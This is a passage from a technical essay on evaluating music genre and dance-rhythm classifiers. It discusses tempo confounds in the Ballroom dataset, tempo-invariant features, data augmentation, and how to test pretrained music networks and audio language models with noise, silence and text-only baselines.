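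If Zhang and Qu's parts share artists as much as random ones would, the line from the 2019 experiment gives an accuracy of about 67% on new artists. This is only a rough guess, because their neural network is unlike anything in that experiment, and even there the highest scores deviated from the line. Running the network again on the strict split would test this estimate and would need no new recordings.

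### Testing on another collection

An artist filter removes one known overlap between training and test recordings. Testing on a collection that other people compiled from other sources may also break links that nobody has noticed. Bogdanov, Porter and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Cross-collection evaluation for music classification tasks* because testing within one collection can be biased and the popular genre collections are small. According to Sturm and Flexer, genre classifiers' accuracy fell on collections not used in their training, even where the genres had the same names.

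Such a failure is hard to interpret because the classifier may have relied on a confound that exists only in the first collection, or the two collections may use a word like "rock" differently. *The AcousticBrainz Genre Dataset* (Bogdanov, Porter and colleagues, 2019) shows how much genre labels can differ between sources. It combines labels from four sources for music in AcousticBrainz, a public database of measurements that volunteers compute from their own music files. For example, AllMusic has a single "pop/rock" genre, while Discogs separates pop from rock. These two sources differed more than any other pair, even though experts and enthusiasts maintain both. The two most similar sources used labels from ordinary users.

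A tester can separate the two explanations by playing a few listeners examples from the old collection and then asking them to label a sample of the new one. If the listeners agree with the new labels and the classifier does not, the classifier's errors can't be due to the labels meaning different things in the two collections.

Liem and Mostert (2020), in *Can't trust the feeling?*, found a way to test classifiers on music that has no ground truth. AcousticBrainz runs several classifiers on every recording, and some of their labels should agree. For example, two genre classifiers with a "classical" label should give it to much the same music. Many recordings also appear more than once because different people submitted them, and the copies should get the same results. Liem and Mostert found several unexpected patterns and concluded that users should not treat the classifiers' output as absolute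 truth.

When two classifiers disagree about what is classical, at least one of them is not detecting classical music, although the comparison can't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two classifiers that both treated quiet recordings as classical would agree and could both be wrong. The main advantage of comparing classifiers is that it works on any music, including the music a user wants to sort.

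### Why success on Extended Ballroom proves little about rhythm

Good results on a second collection can also be misleading. Sturm and Flexer's seven rhythm classifiers scored 62% to 68% on Extended Ballroom, each only about 4 to 8 points below its score on Ballroom, an earlier collection from the same website.

If the website's producers still kept to competition tempi, a classifier that measured only tempo would do well on both collections. Reliance on tempo also explains why these classifiers did no better than chance on stretched recordings, whereas a general ability to recognise rhythm explains only the success on Extended Ballroom.

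The test does show that the classifiers had not merely memorised individual Ballroom recordings, unless the website still offered many of the same tracks, which a tester could check with audio fingerprints. It also shows that they had not learned something peculiar to how the researchers processed their files in 2004. Someone who wants to label more tracks from this website can use the 62% to 68% as an estimate of how accurate the classifiers will be.

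A second collection is useful only to the extent that it differs from the first in the suspected cue. For ballroom rhythms, where that cue is tempo, a better choice would be recordings of bands playing rumbas and cha chas for listeners or social dancers, at whatever tempo suits them. If no such recordings are available, a tester could time-stretch the Extended Ballroom recordings so that all eight dances cover the same range of tempi.

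### Whether larger collections solve the problem

GTZAN's small size is a fault, and critics often call it the main one and recommend moving to a larger dataset. Nine artists can't represent the blues, and recognising each artist would help a classifier less if it were trained on nine hundred. Sturm accepted part of the critics' argument but replied that a larger and more modern dataset may have the same kinds of faults, and that researchers who use one must still design an experiment that can support their conclusion.

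A larger test set reduces random error. If a classifier is right about two thirds of the time on 290 independent recordings, the standard error of its accuracy is about 2.8 percentage points. With a thousand times as many recordings, it is about 0.09. But if 700,000 recordings were collected the same way as the 698 in the Ballroom dataset, tempo and label would be just as closely related, and testing on them would only measure more precisely how well a program can exploit tempo.

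Shared artists also remain a problem in large collections. Flexer and Schnitzer (2010), in *Effects of Album and Artist Filters in Audio Similarity*, studied the effect in more than 250,000 songs. The AcousticBrainz genre dataset covers over two million recordings, and its standard split keeps each album's tracks together but can put the same artist in both the training and test sets. Its creators chose this to keep rare labels, and because artists can release albums in different genres. They supply artist identifiers for anyone who wants to separate artists too. AllMusic and Discogs label whole albums, and the dataset copies each album's genres to all its tracks, so a classifier is marked correct for labelling a quiet piano interlude on a metal album "metal".

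Errors are harder to find in collections too large to check by listening, as Sturm checked GTZAN. The Million Song Dataset came without readily usable genre labels, and several groups added their own. Schreiber (2015) noted in *Improving Genre Annotations for the Million Song Dataset* that nobody had yet evaluated the quality of those labels.

Variety helps more than size, as long as it weakens the link between the confound and the label. Reggae from many decades, countries and studios makes the sound of one studio a poor guide to the genre. A large collection also lets a tester select, for example, equal numbers of rumbas and cha chas at each tempo. AcousticBrainz stores a computed tempo for every recording, which would make this fairly easy for its genres. But its genre dataset contains measurements and no audio, so a tester could not filter or stretch the recordings to check for other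 cues.

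## Removing the tempo cue and training again

At the end of his 2016 study, Sturm left open what DeSPerF would learn if someone broke the link between tempo and label in Ballroom and trained it again. It might learn rhythmic patterns, or it might rely on another cue and only appear to have learned them. He mentioned three ways to try this: using features that don't change with tempo, training on copies stretched to many tempi, and bringing all the recordings to one tempo. Nobody seems to have published the experiment with DeSPerF, but researchers have used versions of all three methods on other systems, and several of these researchers measured accuracy with and without tempo.

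Stretching only the test recordings shows whether a trained system depends on tempo. Retraining shows how well a system can do without it.

### Sampling every bar the same number of times

The bar-length patterns of Dixon and colleagues are the simplest tempo-invariant features. Their program measures loudness at b evenly spaced points in each bar. With r samples of sound per second and a bar of l seconds, the distance between points is

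h = r × l / b

At 120 BPM, a bar of four beats lasts 2 seconds, or 88,200 samples at the CD sampling rate. With 72 points per bar, the points are 1,225 samples apart. At 100 BPM, the bar lasts 2.4 seconds and the points are 1,470 samples apart. The third beat falls 36 points into the bar in both cases, so the two patterns are the same.

Adding features that describe the gaps between notes raised accuracy from 50.1% to 85.7%, and adding tempo raised it to 96.0%. The 85.7% probably still depends partly on tempo, because gaps measured in time get shorter as the music gets faster. The method also needs the correct bar length.

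### Why a logarithmic time axis helps

Other features don't need the tempo at all. Suppose a piece at 120 BPM repeats itself after one, two and four beats. Slowing it to 100 BPM makes every delay 1.2 times as long:

| Repetition | Delay at 120 BPM | Delay at 100 BPM | Change | Change in log₂ of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One beat | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.263 |
| Two beats | 1.0 s | 1.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.263 |
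| Four beats | 2.0 s | 2.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.263 |

On an ordinary time axis, the three peaks move by different amounts and spread apart. On a logarithmic axis they all move by log₂ 1.2, or 0.263, and keep their spacing, because log₂(1.2 × d) = log₂ 1.2 + log₂ d. A program can then slide one curve along the other until they match.

*A Tempo-Insensitive Representation of Rhythmic Patterns* (Jensen, Christensen and Jensen, 2009) represents rhythm with 60 bands covering delays from 0.1 to 4 seconds, each at a delay about 6% longer than the last. Slowing a piece so that it lasts 20% longer moves its peaks by about three bands. The program compares two songs unshifted and with one shifted by a band in either direction, so it ignores small differences in tempo. Larger differences still appear as larger shifts, so a runner could search for the same rhythm at a faster tempo.

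The scale transform goes further and discards the shift completely. For a curve x, it is

D(c) = (1/√2π) ∫ x(e^τ) e^(τ/2) e^(−jcτ) dτ

τ is the logarithm of time, j is the square root of −1, and c corresponds to frequency in an ordinary Fourier transform. The formula describes the curve on its logarithmic axis as a sum of waves, each with a size and a position. Changing the speed by a factor a shifts the curve, which multiplies D(c) by e^(jc ln a) and by a constant that is the same for every c. The first factor changes only the positions of the waves, because its size is always 1. A program therefore gets the same answer at either tempo if it uses only the sizes and ignores their overall scale when comparing two songs.

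This works only if both curves start from the same point, and two recordings rarely start at the same place in the bar. Researchers therefore apply the transform to the autocorrelation, which always starts at a delay of zero and measures how well the note onsets match a delayed copy of themselves.

The autocorrelation loses the position of the bar line but keeps some information about the order of the notes. For example, the cha cha and rumba patterns that both use three quarter notes and two eighth notes have different autocorrelations. Counted in eighth notes, the cha cha notes fall at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the rumba notes at 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7. If each pattern repeats, a delay of three eighth notes aligns two of the cha cha notes with other notes in the pattern, and four of the rumba notes. A delay of four eighth notes aligns four of the cha cha notes and two of the rumba notes.

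*On the Evaluation of Rhythmic and Melodic Descriptors for Music Similarity* (2016) compared several such features on synthesised rhythms with altered timbre, recording quality and tempo, and found that the scale transform was the most invariant. With real bands the invariance is only approximate. A drum hit takes the same time to die away whether the band plays fast or slow, so it fills more of the beat in a fast performance, and the shape of the peaks may still depend somewhat on the tempo.

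### Dances whose tempi overlap

André Holzapfel and Yannis Stylianou developed two tempo-robust methods and tested them on Ballroom and on a collection of six dances from Crete. The Cretan dances have overlapping tempi, five of the six have the same metre, and most excerpts have two string instruments and no percussion. A classifier therefore can't use several of the shortcuts available in Ballroom.

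The first method comes from *Rhythmic Similarity of Music Based on Dynamic Periodicity Warping* (Holzapfel and Stylianou, 2008). It measures how strongly a piece repeats at each rate and looks for the best point-by-point alignment of two such curves. If one piece is the other played faster, the alignment is a straight line, so the method treats departures from a straight line as a difference in rhythm. Comparing the curves after aligning them worked much worse (70.7% against 82.1% on Ballroom), because a flexible alignment can remove differences in rhythm as well as tempo, which makes different dances look alike.

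The second method, from Holzapfel and Stylianou, in *A Scale Transform Based Method for Rhythmic Similarity of Music* (2009), replaces the alignment with the scale transform. Holzapfel, Flexer and Widmer (2011), in *Improving Tempo-Sensitive and Tempo-Robust Descriptors for Rhythmic Similarity*, later compared an improved version with "onset patterns", which tolerate small changes of tempo but not large ones. Each row below gives the best tempo-sensitive method in the paper and its tempo-robust method:

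| Experiment | Ballroom, sensitive | Ballroom, robust | Cretan, sensitive | Cretan, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping, 2008 | 85.5% | 82.1% | 53.8% | 69.0% |
| Scale transform, 2009 | 86.9% | 85.1% | 55.0% | 77.4% |
| Improved features, 2011 | 88.4% | 84.1% | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Sturm's list of Ballroom results gives 85.5% and 86.9% for the first two papers. Both figures come from the tempo-sensitive comparisons, so the evidence that Ballroom's dances can be recognised without tempo is slightly weaker than the list suggests.

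Several cues in Ballroom predict the same labels, so a system can replace one with another. The loss of two to four points on Ballroom may therefore understate how much the sensitive methods had used tempo.

The Cretan results are better evidence about rhythm. The scale transform reached 77.4% accuracy, close to the 76% average of six people who could dance all six dances and were tested on half of the collection. But the evaluation split the recordings at random, so the same performer could appear in both the training and test sets. The scale transform's advantage over tempo-sensitive features also depends on the experimental setup. In the 2011 experiment, which gave each recording the label of its single nearest neighbour, the original scale-transform features reached only 61.5% on Cretan dances, and the improved onset patterns did as well as the improved scale transform.

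Holzapfel and colleagues also altered the tempi of recordings directly. They took 22 songs, one from each class in three collections, and made four versions of each, 10% and 20% faster and slower. For each of the 110 recordings, including the originals, they checked whether the most similar other recording was a version of the same song. It was for 83.6% of recordings with the scale transform and 70.0% with onset patterns, compared with about 4% expected by chance. The scale transform was therefore more robust to tempo changes, but not completely so.

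On a collection of 288 Turkish melodies in six metrical classes, with widely overlapping tempi, the scale transform scored significantly higher than onset patterns, at 56.3% against 46.2%. A computer synthesised these melodies from notation, so differences between studios can't explain the result. On Ballroom and two other collections of popular music, onset patterns scored higher. Holzapfel and colleagues concluded that full tempo invariance suits some music but not all. For example, they say a hip hop beat stays much the same when it is 5 BPM faster but changes character when it is 20 BPM faster. A tester who removes tempo completely may therefore remove something that listeners consider part of the style.

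### Keeping recordings of similar tempo out of the comparison

In *The Modulation Scale Spectrum and Its Application to Rhythm-Content Description* (2014), Marchand and Peeters applied the scale transform separately to 12 frequency bands. Their nearest-neighbour classifier was 93.1% accurate on Ballroom. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when they ignored every training recording whose tempo was within 4% of the test recording's. With the same change, the accuracy of their own version of Holzapfel and Stylianou's method fell from 87.8% to 66.5%. Both of the lower figures exclude the Viennese waltzes, whose tempi are all too close together for this test.

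Marchand and Peeters took the 75.5% to show that their features do not depend on tempo. The fall of nearly 18 points still needs an explanation, because the tempo of its neighbours should not affect a tempo-invariant system. One likely reason is that the rule removes most of the useful examples. Cha cha tempi in Ballroom have a standard deviation of 5.6 BPM, so if they follow a bell curve, the rule removes about 60% of the other cha chas when the track being classified is a cha cha of average tempo. Removing the same number of cha chas at random would show how much of the fall comes from having fewer examples.

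Marchand and Peeters compare their result with 48.4% for the method of Jensen and colleagues, but the two results were obtained under different rules. Jensen and colleagues rejected a candidate only if it had both a similar tempo to the test song and the same label. When the test song is a cha cha, this removes other cha chas at a similar tempo but keeps tangos at that tempo. A system that relies on tempo will therefore do far worse than guessing, so the test is good for exposing such a system but gives a poor estimate of its ordinary accuracy. The earlier methods that Jensen and colleagues compared scored about 20%.

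### Training on stretched copies

A researcher can use data augmentation instead of designing new features. This means adding time-stretched copies of the training recordings, with their original labels, to the training set. If cha chas and tangos both occur at every tempo, tempo no longer helps to separate them, and training should favour other differences between them.

The usual range of time-stretching is too narrow to remove the tempo cue. *A Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning scheme for beat tracking amenable to few-shot learning* (2024) multiplied durations by 0.8 to 1.2 and found that this helped a beat-tracking program. Applied to Ballroom, the same range would spread a rumba at 104 BPM over 87 to 130 BPM and a quickstep at 204 BPM over 170 to 255 BPM, so tempo alone would still separate the two perfectly. A researcher can break the link between tempo and dance label by choosing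 the final tempo of each copy from one range for all dances, such as 90 to 200 BPM, without looking at the label.

Most augmentation studies have a different aim, which is higher accuracy on ordinary recordings. In 2016 Schindler, Lidy and Rauber, in *Comparing Shallow versus Deep Neural Network Architectures for Automatic Music Genre Classification*, added stretched and pitch-shifted copies to three collections. They trained a shallow and a deep network for 100 passes through the data, and also for 200 passes without the copies:

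| Collection | Network | No copies, 100 passes | No copies, 200 passes | Copies, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTZAN | Shallow | 78.1% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| GTZAN | Deep | 78.6% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| ISMIR Genre | Shallow | 85.5% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| ISMIR Genre | Deep | 84.1% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| Latin | Shallow | 92.4% | 93.5% | 92.8% |
| Latin | Deep | 94.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |

The copies made each training pass about four times as long, so the fairer comparison is with 200 passes without them. In that comparison, the copies raised the deep network's accuracy by about one to two points and lowered the shallow network's accuracy on two of the three collections.

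We can learn almost nothing about tempo from these gains, because Schindler and colleagues tested only on unaltered recordings and their networks examined 0.93 seconds of sound at a time, less than two beats at 120 BPM. A network can't learn a bar-length pattern from such short excerpts, whatever the training set contains. *An Analysis of the Effect of Data Augmentation Methods* (2019) is more relevant. It tests genre classification with stretching, pitch shifting and filtering applied in training, testing or both, and reports better robustness to degraded sound.

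The label also has to remain correct after stretching. Rossi, Iacca and Turchet (2025) studied 11 kinds of augmentation on about 400 guitar recordings labelled by emotion in *Advancing guitar emotion recognition through audio data augmentation*. A much slower copy of a cheerful piece may no longer sound cheerful. No genre or rhythm study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained on stretched copies and then measured accuracy across a range of altered tempos.

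The clearest comparison between stretched copies and built-in tempo invariance comes from a related task, finding the first beat of each bar. An ordinary neural network stores a rhythm at one speed and has to learn it again for every other speed. The network in *Downbeat Tracking with Tempo-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (Di Giorgi, Mauch and Levy, 2020) stores each pattern as 64 points covering four beats, then stretches it to 25 different beat lengths before comparing it with the music. What the network learns from an example at one tempo therefore applies to all the others.

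They trained both networks on 160 drum patterns at their original tempi and tested them on versions from about 30% slower to 41% faster, played with different sounds. The tempo-invariant network had an F-score of 0.89 on both the training and test recordings, while the ordinary network's score fell from 0.89 in training to 0.54 in testing. Adding copies about 3% faster and slower to the ordinary network's training set helped, but its accuracy still peaked near the tempi it had trained on. Similarly, Qin and Lerch found that whether augmentation removed the weakness with pitch depended on the choice of shifts.

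On real music, including Ballroom and GTZAN, the invariant network did worse than the ordinary one on its training recordings but better on new ones. Removing a shortcut can therefore improve a classifier even when its training score falls.

### Bringing every recording to one tempo

The third method is to measure each recording's tempo and remove the differences between recordings. Peeters (2005), in *Rhythm Classification Using Spectral Rhythm Patterns*, removed them from the features. His program measures how strongly the music repeats at each rate, then divides the rates by the annotated tempo. Eighth notes occur 240 times a minute at 120 BPM and 200 times a minute at 100 BPM, and dividing by the tempo gives 2 in both cases. He kept 18 of these ratios, from 1/4 to 4.

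The program was 80.8% accurate on Ballroom with these ratios alone, 77.9% with tempo alone, and 90.4% with both. Marchand and Peeters report that a later version by Peeters reached 96.1% with the annotated tempo and 88.0% without it. The ratios also make musical sense, since only the two waltzes, which have three beats to the bar, had a clear repetition at a third of the beat rate.

As in the tempo-only tests, the annotator's choice of beat can carry information about the label. Samba was the only dance with a clear repetition at four times the beat rate. If the annotator had counted sambas twice as fast, as Dixon and colleagues did, that repetition would have been at twice the beat rate, where several other dances also have one. The counting convention may therefore be part of what distinguishes sambas in these features. A computed tempo would avoid this but introduce the tracker's halving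 and doubling errors.

Stretching the recordings themselves to one tempo can leave clues to the original tempo. To reach 120 BPM, a quickstep at 204 BPM must be stretched to 1.7 times its length, and a rumba at 104 BPM shortened to 0.87 times its length. A drum hit that took 0.2 seconds to fade now takes 0.34 seconds in the quickstep and 0.17 in the rumba. A classifier could recover the original tempo from the length of the drum hits or from the artefacts of stretching. Heavily stretched training copies have the same problem. Playing the music again from notation at the new tempo would avoid it, if the notation is available.

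### Looking for the cue that took over

Suppose a researcher retrains DeSPerF by one of these methods, and it then scores 80% and gives the same labels when the test recordings are sped up or slowed down. Tempo can't explain that score. But the bandoneon still occurs only in the tangos, so any network that can detect the instrument could use it as a new shortcut.

The researcher should first check that the removal worked by training a simple program to predict the original tempo from the new features. If the program succeeds, the features still contain tempo information. The researcher should then repeat the single-cue tests on the altered collection. The timbre program of Flexer and colleagues should score about 33% as before, because changing the tempo hardly affects the mix of frequencies. A retrained system that scored 35% would then provide no evidence that it had learned rhythm.

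Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues note that altering the recordings can't control for factors such as the artist. The retrained system therefore also needs a test with an artist filter, which splits the data so that no artist appears in both the training and test sets.

Features computed in several frequency bands need care because they can contain information about which instruments are playing. When Holzapfel and colleagues added bands to the scale transform, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 79.7% on Latin music but did not rise on the synthesised Turkish melodies, which vary little in timbre. The bands may have helped by separating the rhythm of the drums from that of the bass, which is legitimate, or by identifying the instruments. Resynthesising the same rhythms with other instruments would distinguish between these explanations.

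A low score after retraining is also ambiguous. Other tempo-robust systems reach about 85% on Ballroom, so a low score would suggest a problem with DeSPerF's features or training rather than too little rhythm in the recordings to learn from.

The two waltzes can test any system that supposedly ignores tempo, because speed is the most obvious difference between them. Viennese waltzes make up 65 of Ballroom's 698 recordings. A system that could not distinguish them from slow waltzes, and so labelled them all "waltz", could score at most 90.7%. Marchand and Peeters' classifier scored 93.1%, so its features must distinguish the two dances. It may have used rhythm, since Peeters found that slow waltzes have clear eighth notes and Viennese waltzes have few. It may also have used the instruments, or a trace of the tempo that the transform was supposed to remove.

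## Testing pretrained music models and models that answer questions about music

Most of the classifiers described so far learned genre or rhythm from one small collection, so a tester could study all of it. Many newer systems learn from far more music, and the tester may not know which music. Some can also answer a question about music correctly without being given any music.

### Pretrained networks

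A pretrained music network first learns from a large body of music without genre or rhythm labels. One common method hides parts of a recording and trains the network to predict them from the rest. Another, called contrastive training, takes two altered copies of the same music and trains the network to produce similar outputs for both. The network then turns any recording into a list of numbers, and a researcher trains a small classifier to predict labels such as "waltz" or "disco" from those numbers.

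The added classifier can be very simple. *Learning Music Audio Representations With Limited Data* (2025) averages the large network's outputs over each clip and tries one classifier with a single layer and another with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Most of what the system can do therefore depends on what information the large network keeps or discards.

MuQ and MERT are two prominent pretrained music models. In *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025), both matched altered recordings to their originals better than networks trained from scratch, and MuQ performed best overall. *What Makes a Good Layer?* (2026), a study of the layers inside pretrained music models, also refers to the music generator Jukebox and to MARBLE, a shared set of tests for comparing such models.

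### Language models that take in sound

An audio language model combines an audio network with a language model trained on text. *Music Flamingo* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading example. Its audio network produces one set of numbers for every 40 milliseconds of sound, or 750 sets for half a minute. The language model uses these and a typed question to write an answer.

*MusTBench* (2026) compares Music Flamingo with several other models, including Audio Flamingo Next, Qwen3-Omni, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT Audio 1.5. By September, *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) was testing the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

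Music Flamingo's accuracy on GTZAN is 84.45%, about four and a half points below the 88.99% that Zhang and Qu reported for a network trained on GTZAN. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Freeman and Thickstun, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 scored 0.475 on FMA-Small, compared with 0.125 for guessing. Zhang and Qu's network reached 64.52% on the same collection after training on its labels. Gemini had only the names of the eight genres, which include "experimental", "international" and "instrumental", so part of the gap is probably due to unfamiliarity with how FMA uses those words.

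There are fewer results for rhythm. *CMI-Bench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the Ballroom dataset to test whether 11 older audio language models could find beats and the first beat of each bar, but did not test whether they could name the dance. All the models did much worse at finding beats, and at classifying genre, than programs built for each task.

### Test recordings in the training data

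Music Flamingo's training data probably includes some of the songs in GTZAN. GTZAN contains well-known songs by acts such as ABBA and Bob Marley, and Ghosh and colleagues collected about three million songs from many cultures to train the model. Their list of training data doesn't name GTZAN, but it includes material from the Million Song Dataset and a single entry for 30 million examples inherited from an earlier model.

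An artist filter can't solve this problem. Ma and colleagues tested on 290 GTZAN excerpts, the same number as in the strict split that keeps GTZAN's training and test artists apart. Keeping them apart helps little if a model has already learned about a test artist, such as Bob Marley, from another source.

Music Flamingo was trained on FMA, so Lin and colleagues left it out of their genre test, along with other models known to have used the collection. They could not check Gemini 3 because Google has not disclosed its training data. Ma and colleagues found that the best model on a task had usually been trained on closely related data. This is only suggestive, because they tested just 11 models and a model might also do well because its builders concentrated on music.

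A language model can also get a song's genre from text. If it recognises "Dancing Queen", it can return "disco" because many web pages describe the song that way, even if it couldn't classify an unknown disco song. Music experts who compared four models' descriptions of eight songs for Ghosh and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave more detail about famous songs and might be drawing on text. In a second comparison, models put the Brazilian hit "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" at 128 to 140 BPM, although the hit version is at about 96. The researchers note that the faster figures fit club remixes better.

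*MUB* (2026) tries to limit this by hiding the identities of its recordings. A model then can't get the answer from a title, but it may still recognise a famous recording by its sound. New recordings by little-known musicians would be a better safeguard.

### Answers that the question gives away

Many tests of audio language models use multiple-choice questions. For *MuChoMusic*, Weck, Manco and colleagues (2024) used a language model to help write 1,187 questions from people's descriptions of 644 tracks, then had people check the questions against the music. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. One wrong answer is plausible, another fits the music but not the question, and the third fits neither.

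A reader can often rule out two of these options without hearing the music. Someone who always did this and guessed between the other two would score 50% on average. Qwen-Audio, the best of the five models in the original test, scored 51.4%.

*Are you really listening?* (Zang, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) gave the same questions to 11 text-only language models. Eight scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. One question asked which genre best described a piece and offered "acoustic folk", "techno", "features acoustic guitars" and "indie folk". The third option is not a genre, but it hints that the music has guitars, which makes techno unlikely. Ten of the 11 models chose indie folk, the right answer.

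Ghosh and colleagues found a similar flaw in existing training questions. One question about a track's genre offered jazz, classical, rock and spoken word. The correct answer, spoken word, stood out as the only option that wasn't a kind of music. They added wrong options such as an audiobook and a podcast introduction.

Even questions written carefully by people can sometimes be answered without the music. For *HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026), three music theory experts wrote 320 questions and answered one another's without seeing the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 42.7% right from the text alone, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When asked which country a "typical" guitar accompaniment came from, for example, it could choose Brazil as the most famous of the four options.

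A question can also mislead a model by presupposing something false, for example by asking which beat of "this waltz" is loudest when the music has four beats to the bar. *MISHAP-Bench* tested ten models on speech, music and other sounds, and all ten accepted false premises most often in questions about music.

### Replacing the music with noise or silence

A tester can measure how well a model answers from the wording alone by keeping the questions and replacing the audio. Weck and colleagues did this for MuChoMusic with white noise and with a random track from the collection. Only two of the five models, SALMONN and Qwen-Audio, showed a statistically significant drop in accuracy.

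The HumMusQA experiment repeated the test with more recent models:

| Model | Real music | Noise | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.3% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| Music Flamingo | 58.5% | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.9% | 37.8% | 39.8% |

Qwen2.5-Omni scored 21.2 points above the 25% expected from guessing with noise, and 39.3 points above it with the music. The wording alone could therefore account for about 54% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 53% for Music Flamingo and 41% for Gemini. These percentages estimate what the models could get from the text, and a model might rely on the text less when it has real music.

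*Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger effect in MMAU, another widely used test. Five models given silence answered an average of 52.0% of its music questions correctly, and one reached 62.3%. Music Flamingo's 76% on those questions is much less impressive compared with that 62.3% than with the 25% expected from guessing.

Zang and colleagues tried to repair MuChoMusic by writing new wrong answers. They had a language model propose many candidates, then kept those that a text-only model found most tempting. Their measure of a question is

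PI = p(wrong answers) / p(all answers)

where p is the probability that the text-only model assigns. If it gives the right answer 40% and the wrong ones 60% between them, PI is 0.6. The average for the original questions was 0.427, which means that the model put 57% of its probability on the right answer without any music. With the new wrong answers the average was 0.861, leaving only 14% for the right one.

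Text-only models then scored close to chance, as did audio models given noise. This result is partly by design, because the researchers chose wrong answers that a model without music would be likely to pick. It still makes a high score with music more meaningful, and Music Flamingo scored 74.58% on this version. However, 858 of MuChoMusic's questions come from MusicCaps, a collection of captioned clips, and Music Flamingo was trained on another part of that collection. Its developers also used MuChoMusic to identify the model's weak skills and wrote training questions to improve them. The 58.5% on HumMusQA may be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar questions.

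### Genre answers depend on the recording, metre answers barely do

Noise and silence are unusual inputs, so a model's response to them might reveal little about how it handles music. Lin and colleagues instead used a random recording from the same collection. They also replaced multiple-choice questions with direct questions about genre or time signature, and used a second language model to extract the labels from each answer.

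Since a model may name several genres or none, they scored answers with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the labels named by the model that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model named. If the ground truth is pop and the model answers "pop/soft rock", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.667. For a model that always gives exactly one label, F1 equals accuracy.

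| Question | Model | Right recording | Random recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre, with a list of choices | Gemini 3 | 0.475 | 0.110 |
| Genre, with a list of choices | Qwen3-Omni | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| Genre, no list | Gemini 3 | 0.274 | 0.089 |
| Genre, no list | Qwen2-Audio | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Time signature | Qwen3-Omni | 0.877 | 0.856 |
| Time signature | Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Time signature | Gemini 3 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
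| Time signature | Music Flamingo | 0.698 | 0.709 |

The genre answers clearly depend on the recording, but they also depend strongly on the wording of the question. Without a list of genres, Gemini's recall was 0.367 and its precision 0.219, so it named about 1.7 of the collection's genres per recording. With the list, it named about one, and its score rose by 20 points. Qwen2-Audio named more genres with the list, about 2.3 per recording, and its score fell to 0.256.

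The time signature scores are higher but mean much less. Of the 979 recordings, 844 are in 4/4, so a program that always answered "4/4" would score about as well as the best model. That program's normalised accuracy over the six time signatures would be one in six.

The only time signature Music Flamingo gave was 4/4, and its precision and recall imply that it gave a time signature for only about two thirds of the recordings. One stage of its training may encourage it to answer "4/4", because that stage rewards captions for matching a list of facts that includes the metre, and "4/4" matches the listed metre for most songs.

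Lin and colleagues conclude that no model answered more accurately when given the right recording. That seems too strong for Gemini 3. Its scores with and without the right recording differ by about six points, and with 979 recordings the standard error of that difference is about two points. Gemini 3 probably extracted a little information about metre, but it was less accurate than a program that always outputs "4/4".

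Passing this kind of test is only a first step. It shows that something in the recording affects the model's answer about genre, but not whether that is the instruments, the singer or an inaudible hum.

### Finding tempo inside a network

Researchers study what musical information a pretrained network contains by training a small program, called a probe, to predict a musical property from the numbers the network computes from a recording. If a probe can predict the tempo of new recordings, those numbers contain information about tempo. The same method works for metre, with labels such as three or four beats to the bar.

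*Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) addresses a side effect of contrastive training. A network that learns to represent a recording and its time-stretched copy similarly may discard the information needed to measure tempo later. The paper uses probes for tempo, key, pitch and descriptive tags.

A successful tempo probe doesn't show that the network's genre labels depend on tempo, because the added classifier may ignore that information. Write the network's numbers for a recording as a list x, and suppose the probe estimates tempo by multiplying each number by a weight from a list w and adding up the results, written w·x. The classifier computes its score for "disco" in the same way with other weights, v·x. If w has length 1, a tester can remove what this probe reads by replacing x with

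x′ = x − (w·x)w

The disco score then falls by (w·x)(v·w). If v·w is zero, the score doesn't change, however accurate the probe is. For example, if one number in x recorded tempo and another recorded brightness, a classifier that used only brightness would return the same labels even if the tempo number were deleted.

If the labels change after the removal, the classifier was using the deleted information. That information may include more than tempo, since anything that correlates with tempo in the collection can end up in the same weights. Traces of tempo may also remain in a form this probe can't detect.

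Ballroom is a poor collection for tempo probes because each of its dances has a narrow tempo range. If a network recognised cha chas only by their pattern, a probe could predict about 120 BPM for each of them and usually be close. The network would appear to encode tempo when it encoded only which dance was playing. Stretching the recordings before training the probe, so that every dance covers the same tempi, avoids this.

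### How to run a tempo test on these models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to stretch recordings and check whether a pretrained network or an audio language model keeps its rhythm labels. The nearest work measures other things. *Learning Music Audio Representations With Limited Data* alters recordings only at test time, which is the right design, but it tests general descriptions of music. The fingerprinting study stretched and filtered recordings to see whether MuQ and MERT could still identify the track.

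For a pretrained network with an added classifier, the tester can use the procedure that Sturm applied to DeSPerF. If accuracy falls sharply on stretched recordings, the tester can then retrain only the small classifier, using copies of recordings at many tempi. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the network's representation already contained a better cue than tempo, which the classifier had not used. If accuracy stayed low, the network might have discarded the rhythmic pattern, or the classifier might be too simple to extract it.

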